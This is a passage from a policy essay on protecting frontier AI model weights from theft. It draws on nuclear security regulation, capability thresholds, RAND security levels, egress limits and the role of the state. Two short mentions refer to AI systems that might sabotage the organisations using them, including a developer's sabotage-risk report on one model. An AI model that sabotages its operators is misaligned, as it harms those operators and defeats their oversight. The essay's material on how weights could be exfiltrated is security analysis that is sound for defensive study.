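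Aschenbrenner argues that the lost speed is worth it, because keeping 90 percent of America's pace in AI research is better than losing the whole lead to theft. That is true if theft is otherwise nearly certain, but how much a slowdown affects the lead depends on how fast the rival is moving. If the rival advances at 80 percent of the American pace, a 10 percent slowdown halves the rate at which the lead grows. Judged only by its effect on the lead, perfect security would then be worth the slowdown only if the chance of losing the whole lead without it were above 50 percent. If the rival made no progress of its own, the threshold would be 10 percent. This calculation leaves out the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with stolen weights, which is a reason to accept some delay even when the lead is safe.

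A design basis threat for weights should therefore include rules on who may copy them and where readable copies may exist, whatever attacker it describes. Governments should also try to find out whether rivals have stolen models, and decide in advance how to warn a developer without exposing the source of the intelligence.

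## Matching protection to danger when capabilities rise quickly

Under the graded approach to nuclear security, the strength of protection depends on how much harm the loss of an asset could cause. A secret bomb design stays dangerous for decades, and the potential harm from stolen plutonium hardly changes in a century, so officials can decide once how strictly to guard them. Model weights are harder to grade, because each new model can do more than the last and a stolen one may be out of date within months.

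### Categories for nuclear material

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty that sets minimum standards for its members, sorts material into three categories by type, enrichment and mass. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes Category I as the material that could lead most directly to an improvised nuclear weapon. In the amended treaty, Category I begins at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent, if the material has not been through a reactor. The table adds the lower categories and the treaty's minimum protection for material in storage during international transport.

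| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Minimum protection in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | As for Category II, with access only for vetted people and guards in close contact with response forces |
| II | 500 g to 2 kg | 1 to 5 kg | Constant surveillance, a physical barrier and few entrances |
| III | 15 to 500 g | 15 g to 1 kg | Controlled access |

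An operator can find the category of a new delivery on the day it arrives by weighing it and testing its enrichment. The category then stays the same because the danger depends on the material's physical properties. The main isotope of plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a 2-kilogram ingot loses about 0.3 percent of its plutonium in a century. A skilled designer can make a bomb with less plutonium than a beginner, but the Category I threshold of 2 kilograms leaves some margin because it is a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. States agreed on these thresholds in 1979 and kept them when they amended the treaty in 2005.

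The treaty lets a state lower the category of some used reactor fuel by one level while its radiation is strong enough to endanger a thief. The fuel returns to the higher category as the radiation fades, but this happens at a known rate, so an operator can work out the date of the change years ahead.

Fixed categories also suit nuclear material because it is hard to get. Lackner and Kara say a non-state group might be able to build a crude device from public information, which makes access to the material the main obstacle. If anyone could buy plutonium, strictly protecting one ingot would achieve little.

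### Thresholds for models

AI companies decide how strongly to protect weights by what the model can do. Anthropic based its September 2023 policy on what it calls if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including against weight theft, if a model passes a certain level of ability. According to METR, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. Nine of these policies used capability thresholds, and eleven covered the security of weights.

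Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table lists the three thresholds relevant to weight theft. A fourth covers AI systems that might sabotage the organisations using them.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
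| Significantly help people with a basic science degree to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types of these weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious research projects to find stronger security | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |

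Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover attacks by states that target the company specifically, while SL4 is meant to stop OC4 attackers, who have state help. So Anthropic recommends a higher grade of security for its more dangerous models than it promises, and it says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR compared, has two levels. A model rated High in biology and chemistry can meaningfully help a novice create known threats. A model rated Critical can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment without human intervention. A High model needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if the company never releases it.

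Google DeepMind, in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets a critical capability level at the minimum ability each would need. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it lets attackers with low or medium resources cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo complained that an earlier version of DeepMind's framework assigned only SL2 to a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI's framework named no concrete security measures.

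These thresholds depend much more on judgment than a weight in kilograms does. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress from the fastest sustained rate the company saw without much help from AI. To measure that, the company has to look back over at least three generations of models. The policy also allows the company to act when it expects a doubling, but that expectation is again a matter of judgment.

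### The grade comes after the model

Uranium's category is known before a facility accepts delivery. A developer can't test a finished model's abilities until training has produced the weights, which are by then already on its machines. The law that Mitch and colleagues sketch would have the same problem, because the government would assign a risk tier only after the company registered the model, and the security plan would come later still. The law would help with later models at the same tier, but the first dangerous model would have no approved plan when one was most needed.

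Testing also tends to understate what a thief could do with a model. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but a thief has months to try better techniques and can train the model further. A test result is therefore closer to a lower bound on the danger than to a measurement of it.

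It gets harder to show that a model hasn't crossed a capability threshold as the model approaches it. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but said that the decision needed assessments that were "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It sensibly published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on that judgment alone. The equivalent for theft would be to protect a borderline model as though it had crossed the threshold.

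The public may not know that the most dangerous weights exist. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, and that its staff were heavily using the more capable one. Rosen and Covino point out in *After Mythos*, a memo for the US government, that developers usually use their strongest models internally before release or instead of it. But the government's testing agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release. A grading system that starts at release would miss the months when a theft could do the most damage.

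### How long a stolen model is worth having

Losing the newest model becomes more dangerous with each generation, because each can do more. But the advantage a thief gets from any one model shrinks as other developers catch up and some of them publish their weights. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models lagged the best closed ones by about four months. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier.

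Falling training costs also reduce the advantage of stealing weights. RAND found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model that took 100 million dollars' worth of computing to train would cost about 35 million a year later and 12.5 million after two years. A thief who got the weights after two years would therefore save an eighth as much as one who got them on the first day. The trend may have changed since 2023. Cheaper computing would reduce the saving further.

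Suppose a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models match it four months after that. The weights would give a thief something unavailable elsewhere for about seven months. With an egress limit of one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about three months, so even a thief who starts on the first day and escapes detection would have about four months of advantage left. For a rival state, a slow leak may be worth much less than a fast one, so egress limits do some good even when they fail to prevent a theft.

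Weapon designs need decades of protection, while most model weights may need less than a year. After that, a developer could delete surplus copies or move the model to cheaper storage. The site still needs permanent protection, though, because a spy who keeps access to the network could steal each new model stored on the same machines.

When a model loses its advantage over others, the effect depends on who wants to steal it. A state that wants to overtake its rivals cares about its lead, which disappears when everyone has an equal model. A terrorist wants a particular ability, such as help with a biological weapon, and that ability is just as dangerous after open models catch up. But guarding the closed model no longer keeps the ability from the terrorist, who can download an equivalent model.

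The argument for short protection depends on open models continuing to catch up, and they may stop at the abilities that matter most. Anthropic judged the cyber abilities of its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for a public release, according to Rosen and Covino. Developers of open models could reach the same conclusion, or their governments could forbid publication. The four-month lag describes general ability in models that developers chose to publish, so it can't be used to predict when an open model would have an ability that every responsible developer refuses to publish. In that case, the advantage from a theft could last for years.

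Somebody might publish an equally dangerous model, since developers in many countries are competing and the cost of training keeps falling. But guarding a model for an extra year only costs some money and is somewhat inconvenient, whereas relaxing protection too early can put a dangerous ability permanently within anyone's reach. A developer should therefore lower the protection only after tests find that an openly available model has the same dangerous abilities. Setting an expiry date in advance would mean relying on a forecast of other people's decisions.

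### How quickly the rules change

The NRC has changed its description of the attacker three times since it first put one into its regulations.

| Year | What the NRC did | What prompted it | Years since the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Wrote the attacker into its regulations | Concern about terrorism during the 1970s | – |
| 1994 | Added a vehicle bomb | An intruder who drove through the gate at the Three Mile Island plant, and the truck bomb at the World Trade Center, both in February 1993 | 15 |
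| 2003 | Ordered operators to prepare for a stronger attacker | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | 9 |
| 2007 | Put the stronger attacker into the regulations and added a cyber attack | An act of Congress in 2005 | 4 |

The NRC took about a year and a half to respond to the events of 1993 and again to those of 2001. Other regulators have been much slower. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) that the cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants had gone more than ten years without an update. Long gaps between updates may do little harm in physical security, because attackers' weapons change slowly, but they do more harm in computing.

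The table also shows that the NRC relies on public events to learn that its description is out of date. The World Trade Center bombing was public knowledge within hours. Thefts of weights are much harder to notice, so a regulator that waits for one before revising the description may wait a long time.

AI has advanced over much shorter intervals. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level in cybersecurity in February 2026 and named GPT-6 Astra its first at the Critical level on 1 September, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* and *Path to Astra* (both 2026). OpenAI's framework reserves Critical for abilities that create a kind of severe threat with no ready precedent. The two ratings came seven months apart, less than half the time the NRC needed to respond to the attacks of 2001. OpenAI made both ratings itself, and the first was a precaution, so the models'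 real abilities may have risen over a longer period.

Companies do revise their own rules quickly. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in less than three years, and five of the nine versions date from February to July 2026. But quick revisions can also loosen rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic first promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current version commits it to a delay only in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

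### Attackers with better tools

The protection needed depends on the attacker's strength as well as the danger from the model, and AI is changing both. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of software tasks a model can finish 80% of the time doubles about every four months. If that continued for 12 to 18 months, which the IAEA gives as an example of a review interval, the length would grow by a factor of about 7 to 19 between reviews.

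Completing longer tasks in a test doesn't translate directly into successful break-ins. Real networks have defenders, who can use the same models, and an AI with a good test score may still fail one task in five. Nevo argues that attackers will nonetheless benefit first, since they can use a new tool at once, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval and deploy it across critical systems. That seems right for the months after a new model appears, but it is less clear over several years, because defenders can use AI to find and remove flaws that attackers would otherwise keep using.

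There are already signs that defenders have less time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will give software makers 30 days, instead of 90, to fix serious flaws that its models find before it makes them public. The company said that the old norm was based on fixes at human speed and little chance of somebody else finding the same flaw, and that neither still held. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, plans to reach 30 days by January 2028. These deadlines are only indirect evidence about attackers, but both organizations have good information on how fast AI finds flaws, and anyone with a similar model can find the same ones.

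This change particularly affects RAND's classes of attacker, because they describe resources. If the "several months" of an OC3 operation means four, its ten professionals do 40 months of work in total. The 100 people in an OC4 operation do 1,200 months of work over a year, or 30 times as much. If AI tools made each person in the OC3 team 30 times as productive, the team could do as much work as the OC4 one. That would take about five years if productivity doubled every year. It would take less than two if productivity doubled as fast as the length of tasks in the tests, but such rapid growth is very unlikely. The OC4 attackers would still have things that AI doesn't supply, such as legal cover and agents on the ground.

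A description of an attacker's budget and number of people could stay the same while better AI tools made the attacker much more dangerous. A nuclear regulator also has to revise its description when attackers get new weapons, but it can usually see the new weapons. A description based on resources goes out of date without any visible change, such as a new group or a larger budget. Officials could deal with this by stating which AI tools the attacker has, for example "ten professionals with the best openly available models and no usage restrictions", and by repeating staged attacks with each new generation of tools.

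### Why protection triggered by a threshold is late

RAND has designed security controls to protect model weights against organised criminals and insiders, and estimates that a developer could introduce them step by step in six to twelve months. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from a catalogue published by the US government's standards body.

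Reaching SL5 takes years. Thiergart and colleagues devote their first draft to the measures with the longest lead times, such as special buildings and secure chips, because a company cannot add them at short notice. Chip makers need years to develop security features, and a customer cannot influence a design that is already settled. The draft notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for some of their protection, and that commercial chip makers do not design against physical attacks. The target date is 2028 or 2029, two to three years after the draft. The task force also wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, once the slow parts are ready.

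These building times give a rough timeline. Suppose a developer finishes training a model at month 0, finds after a month of testing that it has crossed a threshold, and then starts building the protection that the threshold requires. The developer uses the model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models match it at month 7, as before. The last column assumes, for illustration only, a 2 percent chance of theft in each month before the new protection is ready.

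| Protection | Ready at month | Months after open models catch up | Chance of a theft before it is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, started after the tests | 7 to 13 | 0 to 6 | 13 to 23 percent |
| SL5, started after the tests | 25 to 37 | 18 to 30 | 40 to 53 percent |
| SL5, with the slow parts built beforehand | 7 | 0 | 13 percent |

On these assumptions, neither level is ready before the model that triggered it stops giving a thief an advantage, unless SL3 is finished as fast as RAND thinks possible. The new protection benefits later models, which will be more capable and may need a higher level by then. An attacker who is in the network throughout the work could steal several generations of weights, so the theft column includes every month of that work.

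The timeline is too pessimistic for a company that has already done much of the work. Anthropic had its ASL-3 protections a year before RAND published its estimate, so it would presumably need less time to meet SL3. A company can also close the worst gaps first, since some of the 262 controls help before all of them are in place. The conclusion changes much more if open models do not catch up, because protection that arrives at month 25 would still be useful for the original model, provided nobody had already stolen it.

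Holding back a model's release doesn't protect its weights, because a thief can steal them before release. A delay protects them only if it comes before training. Anthropic delayed training in late 2026. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January 2027, by at least six weeks, to improve its protection of weights and its standards for alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no security incident had caused it. The company said it might extend the delay. Six weeks is enough to finish work already under way, but it is a quarter or less of the time RAND allows for SL3.

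### Starting earlier

A developer could start building when it expects to cross a threshold, without waiting for a test to confirm it. How early depends on the building time, *B*, and the time in which the relevant ability doubles, *D*. To be ready in time, the developer has to start when the ability is still smaller than the threshold by a factor of:

2^(*B*/*D*)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do a task that takes a skilled person a month, or about 170 working hours, and that task length doubles every four months. A developer that needs a year to build SL3 would have to start when models could manage tasks an eighth as long, or about 21 hours. If SL5 takes three years, the work should start when models can manage tasks 1/512 as long, or about 20 minutes. A model at that level shows no obvious sign of danger, so a test for danger would trigger the work far too late.

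Forecasts of this kind can easily be wrong. If the ability doubled every three months instead of four, the company that started SL3 at 21 hours would have nine months instead of twelve and finish three months late. If it doubled every six months, the company would finish half a year early. Progress can also come in jumps, and an average growth rate doesn't show which model will bring the next big one. Anthropic described its strongest internal model in August as a noticeable improvement, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview, according to SC Media.

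Anthropic tried something similar. Its first policy included a safety buffer, so that its tests would give warning while a model was still well below a threshold. The buffer was a sixfold increase in scaling, roughly the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. In 2024 the company acknowledged that it had not designed one set of tests to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. The current policy gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold increase together. If that happened every year, even a reliable sixfold buffer would last only about ten months, which might be enough time to build SL3 but not SL5.

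A better use for forecasts is to choose which long projects to start, since an error of six months matters less for a building that takes three years. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, asks signatories to define at least one risk tier that their model has not yet reached. A regulator could also require the company to state how long the protection for that tier would take to build and when it expects to reach the tier. The company is already late if it expects to reach the tier before the protection could be finished.

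Rosen and Covino propose that US intelligence agencies track indicators of approaching danger and tie them to responses agreed beforehand, such as stronger export controls. Agreeing in advance avoids the delay of arguing over what to do. The same idea could work for model weights if an indicator triggered the release of construction money or the start of staff vetting.

### Regular reviews

Scheduled reviews are easier to introduce than forecasts. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly. If an ability doubles about every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 between reports, far less than it would over the IAEA's 12 to 18 months. Very frequent reviews can produce weaker evidence, however. In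 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six because rushed tests were of lower quality.

Reviews also don't speed up construction. If protection takes two years to build, a review every three months will find the same gap eight times. Reviews are more useful for things a company can change quickly, such as the AI tools the attacker is assumed to have, the time allowed for installing a software fix, and the egress limit. A review is also a good time to check whether open models have caught up with an older model, so that the developer can stop paying to guard it so strictly.

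### Building ahead

The remaining option is to build the parts that take a long time before anyone knows whether a model will need them. The SL5 task force and Nevo both want to create the option of strong security without using it immediately. Nevo thought that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the United States would still be years away from being able to do it. RAND said in 2024 that if AI systems became much more capable within a few years, investment would have to start at once.

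Nevo suggests starting with small pilot facilities that, like RAND's sealed sites, would only run finished models. They would test the technology and could also house models in an emergency, when the need for protection is discovered only after training. This most directly addresses the problem of grading a model after it exists, because moving a file to a secure building is much faster than constructing the building. It would not undo a theft before the move. Full-scale SL5 facilities would follow, and Nevo estimates they would cost tens of billions of dollars, so governments would probably have to pay for much of them.

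Building ahead can waste money, because chips and models change quickly and a secure site designed in 2026 might suit the models of 2029 badly. The protection may also come too late. Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If both forecasts are right, the protection will arrive in the same year as the automated researchers or a year later. Still, a company that already has the buildings and chips can switch to stronger protection in months, while one that starts from nothing needs years, and money can't shorten some of the steps.

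Mitch and colleagues say that good regulation should be proportional, with requirements that match a firm's risk and capacity. Building protections in advance seems to conflict with this, because companies must spend heavily on a danger that may never appear. The conflict is smaller if the rules separate construction from use. A company would build the slow parts based on a forecast, and start the measures that make daily work harder only when a new training run was likely to cross a threshold. It would then assign the weights the higher grade from the first day of training, and lower the grade afterwards if careful tests showed the model to be less capable than feared. Small models far behind the frontier could be exempt.

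As in the nuclear graded approach, protection for weights should depend on the harm a theft could cause, but a fixed table can't measure that harm, and testing the finished model measures it too late. A design basis threat for weights should therefore set a provisional grade before training begins, require lengthy construction to start based on a forecast, and specify the attacker's AI tools as well as their people and money. Reviews should happen at least every six months and after any new model that makes attackers noticeably stronger.

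## Whether companies should have to withstand a foreign state

Protecting weights from the most capable states would require new buildings, new chips and tens of billions of dollars, and it is not obvious that a private company should have to provide them. American nuclear regulators faced a similar question in the 1960s and excused reactor owners from defending against the country's enemies.

### The line in nuclear regulation

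In 1967, some people feared that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, responded with *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967). The rule exempts companies applying for a reactor licence from having to protect against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". It was still in the regulations at the end of 2025, as section 50.13 of Title 10.

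A federal court upheld the rule in 1968 (Hall 2009, *Public Citizen v. NRC*). The commission had argued that nobody could practicably design a reactor to withstand the full range of modern weapons, that the country's defence and security forces were the real safeguard, and that the whole nation shared the risk of an enemy attack.

When the NRC decided in 1994 to require barriers against vehicle bombs, the nuclear industry argued that the 1967 rule also excused it from this requirement. The NRC replied that building a vehicle barrier was much more practical than stopping a missile. By 2003 the NRC was describing its design basis threat as the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to meet under existing law, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

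The NRC gave the same reason for its current description of the attacker in *Design Basis Threat* (2007). Private guards generally have only the weapons that civilians can get, so the NRC thought it unreasonable to describe an attacker whom only military weapons could stop. That limit can rise if guards get stronger weapons, which Congress had recently let the NRC authorise.

This limit depends on what the attackers can do, whoever they work for. The operator must defend against a foreign government's agents if their weapons and numbers fit the description, while a private gang too strong for the description is beyond the design basis. Some members of the public wanted a sharp boundary between the plant's duties and the government's. The NRC thought a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable. It expected guards to keep resisting a stronger attacker, though less effectively, while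 outside forces came to help.

The hardest case was an attack by airliner. Campaigners had asked the NRC to make plants put up shields of steel beams and cables, but the NRC refused and left air attacks out of the design basis threat. The advocacy group Public Citizen, a local campaign group and New York State challenged the NRC in court, and two of the three judges sided with the NRC. Judge Hall reasoned that guards can fight gunmen or the driver of a truck, but only anti-aircraft weapons can stop a plane, and private guards rightly don't have them. She also accepted that federal agencies were working to prevent such attacks and that plants had measures to limit the damage.

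The third judge, Sidney Thomas, agreed that the NRC could divide the work between private guards and the government, but thought it had not justified leaving out aircraft. The NRC relied on its own engineering studies, which found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release dangerous radioactivity. Thomas objected that every study in the court's record suggested that some plants might not withstand an airliner. His objection matters for AI because excusing a company from defending against a threat is safe only if someone else is actually dealing with it.

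Someone other than the company usually guards against an armed attack by a state. Such an attack would be an act of war, which soldiers, treaties and the threat of retaliation exist to prevent. The victim would notice it at once and would probably know who was responsible. The government also watches the sky more thoroughly than it could watch every road and waterway, as Judge Hall pointed out. And a state that wants material for a bomb has little reason to raid an American plant when it could make its own.

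The operator's share of the work could still change. A separate rule requires designers of new reactors to assess the effects of an airliner crash, but it will lapse in April 2027 unless the NRC extends it, according to ANS's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*. The NRC also wants to replace some detailed security requirements with broader performance goals. It estimated in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) that its proposed changes would save $561 million to $1 billion over 30 years.

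### Why the line is hard to draw for weights

Foreign intelligence services would be the leading suspects in any theft of model weights. Nobody has publicly confirmed that one has stolen any, so the suspicion rests on their motives and record. The AI policy researcher Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, cites the Chinese hackers who took millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. Such a service can steal from within its own country, deny it, and expect that the theft won't start a war.

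A threat description that left out foreign states would therefore leave out the attackers that developers have most reason to fear. Anthropic's 2025 standard left out states that target the company specifically. A description that included the strongest states would require a company to hold off a thousand people with a billion dollars, the rough limit of RAND's top attacker class.

Excluding attackers by nationality would also be unworkable. Soldiers attacking a reactor would be easy to recognise, but a developer watching an intruder on its network often can't tell a state agency from a criminal gang, or from a gang that sells to a state. After any theft, the company could blame a foreign government and claim it had no duty to stop one. Nationality is a poor guide to an attacker's strength, too. The leading cyber powers run far more OC4 operations than OC5 ones, and an exemption for states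 would cover both.

The NRC's 2007 test avoids this problem because it ignores whom the attackers work for. However, the NRC wrote it for guards who physically fight attackers. Judge Hall found it reasonable to leave aircraft attacks out of the design basis threat partly because guards would have nobody to fight, and an AI company's staff can't physically fight a remote hacker either. Taken literally, the test would excuse the company from defending against any attack over a network.

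The NRC's other reason, that private guards can't have military weapons, hardly applies to weights. US law generally stops a company from breaking into its attackers' computers, and only governments can read foreign agencies' messages. But a company is free to encrypt its weights, cap outgoing data and install one-way links. It is limited mostly by money, skill and reluctance to slow its research. US nuclear law does not let the NRC consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate, so a regulator under the same law would struggle to excuse AI companies on those grounds.

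The government also does not cover the gap the way it covers airspace, where aircraft are few and closely regulated. The traffic entering an AI company's network is more like traffic on ordinary roads, and no agency watches all of it.

### How strong an attacker to plan for

Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to secure weights against well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders who believe AI should be free, but they consider security against the most capable states implausible. They argue that closing every route for espionage could take years of extreme effort and would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. At most of these companies, they say, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers. They also think it might be far worse for dangerous weights to become public than for a rival superpower to steal them, because terrorists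 are much more likely than a superpower to build biological weapons.

Their target also fits their wider strategy. They expect rival states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. They therefore see heavily fortified data centres as destabilising, much as missile defences were in the Cold War. An attacker who can sabotage a training run can probably copy the weights too, so good protection against theft would also weaken the threat of sabotage. Anyone who doubts that such threats would keep the peace has less reason to accept the lower target.

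The argument about staff is strong against keeping every idea secret but much weaker against protecting weights. A company could require clearances only for the few people able to copy weights and let everyone else use the models. The argument about publication assumes that a rival state would keep its stolen copy safe, but that copy would be a second target for criminals and disloyal staff, and the original developer could not protect it. The lower security target is also harder to meet than it sounds, because Hendrycks and colleagues count small hostile states among the groups that must not get weights, and a small state can have very good hackers.

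The best evidence for pessimism is probably Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran took serious steps to secure it, but Israel and the United States still sabotaged it with Stuxnet, an attack that reportedly cost about a billion dollars. Brundage, who takes the pessimists seriously but disagrees with them, mentions the case. Natanz shows that a determined state can get something harmful into a well-guarded site. It is weaker evidence about stealing weights, because a thief also has to get about a terabyte of data out.

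Brundage accepts that companies will probably fail to protect most of their research secrets, which a person can remember and pass on in a sentence. He thinks weights are easier to protect because they are large and almost nobody, even among researchers, needs direct access to them. He would require several people to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre. The data centre's cables would carry only approved kinds of request and answer, up to a daily limit, and well-funded testers would repeatedly check that this worked.

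He also points out that companies routinely protect the secret keys behind secure websites, even though billions of people depend on those keys. The comparison is encouraging but too favourable, because a key can stay inside one small device, while a large model has to spread across many chips to run. Brundage wrote that confidential computing could not yet handle models of the size that companies sell, and that nobody had tested it enough against serious attackers. Developers have since made some progress on releasing keys only to approved hardware, but there is still little public evidence that this withstands a state.

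His aim is to make stealing the weights cost much more than making an equivalent model. A simple calculation shows what that would take:

expected cost of a theft = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that it succeeds

If an OC4 operation costs 10 million dollars and has a 5 percent chance of success, a thief can expect to spend 200 million dollars for each success. If making an equivalent model costs a billion dollars, stealing one costs a fifth as much. The developer would have to push the chance of success below 1 percent to make theft more expensive. A billion-dollar OC5 operation would cost as much as making the model, even if it were certain to succeed.

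Judged by cost alone, then, the cheaper operations are more worrying. But a state that can't get enough chips can't make an equivalent model at any price, so it may be willing to pay far more than a billion. A state can also reuse its tools, which lowers the cost of each attempt. Brundage's aim is therefore a reasonable minimum, but a determined superpower might still pay for the theft.

The third group, which includes RAND and the task force behind the draft SL5 standard, thinks sites able to resist the strongest states can be built with government help. Nevo says no existing site or security plan allows full use of frontier models while defending them against such states. He doubts the market will produce one, because a company suffers only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind its rivals if it alone pays for better security. Under his proposal, the government would own the full-scale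 sites and partnerships with companies would run them, as at the Department of Energy's laboratories. The Defense Department would handle physical security, and the intelligence agencies counter-intelligence.

Under this plan, no company has to match a state by itself. Nuclear security is similarly divided between private operators, who guard commercial plants, and government sites, which hold the weapons and reportedly plan for an attacking force three times as large. Excusing private operators from defending against the strongest attackers is easier to justify when the government itself guards the most dangerous assets. For AI, the equivalent would be to move a model to a government site once its abilities passed a certain threshold.

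So far, the evidence that such sites would work comes from designs and from experience with their parts. Nobody has publicly reported building one for frontier models and letting a state's best hackers attack it. A government that owns the building could also easily take or misuse what is inside, which would worry the companies and their foreign customers. Before the move, the government and the companies would have to agree on who may copy the weights.

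### What the state could contribute

Governments could do a lot before anyone finishes such a site, starting with warnings. The NRC reviews threats with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and keeps details such as specific weapons in secret documents that it can update without changing the public rule. Industry representatives can read them if they have clearance and need the information. The same arrangement would suit weights, with a public rule that names the class of attacker and a secret supplement that lists the tools and methods foreign services are using that month.

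Some company staff would need clearances to read the supplement, and Nevo wants the government to speed these up for key people. But warnings cover only what the agencies have seen, and an agency may withhold one to protect its source, as happened with the Los Alamos spy Theodore Hall.

Governments can also help AI companies guard against insider threats. Nevo proposes that intelligence agencies collect information specifically on foreign plans against AI systems, and that staff have a clear way to report threats and suspicious approaches. He cites nuclear regulation as a precedent for changing employment law to allow closer screening. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the government tell developers about people whom another AI company has dismissed as a serious security risk. That could stop a dismissed spy from moving to another developer, but a mistake could end an innocent person's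 career, so anyone reported this way should be able to challenge it.

Testing may be the state's most distinctive contribution. Nevo wants the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every three months, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. These agencies could imitate a hostile state far better than commercial testers can. But Nevo would also require companies to fix serious findings quickly, so each flaw used in a test would probably stop working there and perhaps elsewhere, and the agencies might want to save their best ones for spying abroad. Passing a government test would therefore be better evidence of security than passing a commercial one, but it still would not show that the site could stop a foreign service's best attempt.

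Much of this was missing in the spring of 2026. Rosen and Covino were still asking the NSA to extend its voluntary partnerships with industry to frontier developers. They also wanted the White House to speed up standards for secure AI data centres and to start a small pilot with companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which holds most of the federal government's expertise in frontier AI, concentrated on testing models and had no statutory authority. Rosen and Covino thought it needed at least $84 million a year.

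The April memorandum on distillation promised companies some help against copying through their own services, but it was not a plan for guarding weights. As of October 2026, the SL5 standard is still a draft, and there is no public sign of a finished site that meets it or of regular government test attacks on AI companies' networks. Some of this work may be secret, but a company can't rely on help it doesn't know about, and the public can't judge whether that help is enough.

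### Why the threat of retaliation is weak

The state can also threaten to punish whoever steals the weights, through sanctions, criminal charges or attacks on the thief's own systems. This deters theft only if the thief expects the victim to notice the theft, identify the culprit and act. The table compares an armed attack on a reactor with a theft of weights. All the percentages are invented, and the last row assumes success is worth a billion dollars to the attacker.

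| | Armed attack on a reactor | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the victim notices | 100% | 30% |
| Chance that it then identifies the attacker | 95% | 50% |
| Chance that it then retaliates | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that the attacker suffers retaliation | 86% | 7.5% |
| Harm that retaliation must do to outweigh the gain | $1.2 billion | $13 billion |

To deter the attacker, retaliation for stealing weights would have to be about 11 times as harmful as retaliation for attacking the reactor. The attacker may doubt that any government would go that far over a copied file, and so expect an even lower chance of retaliation.

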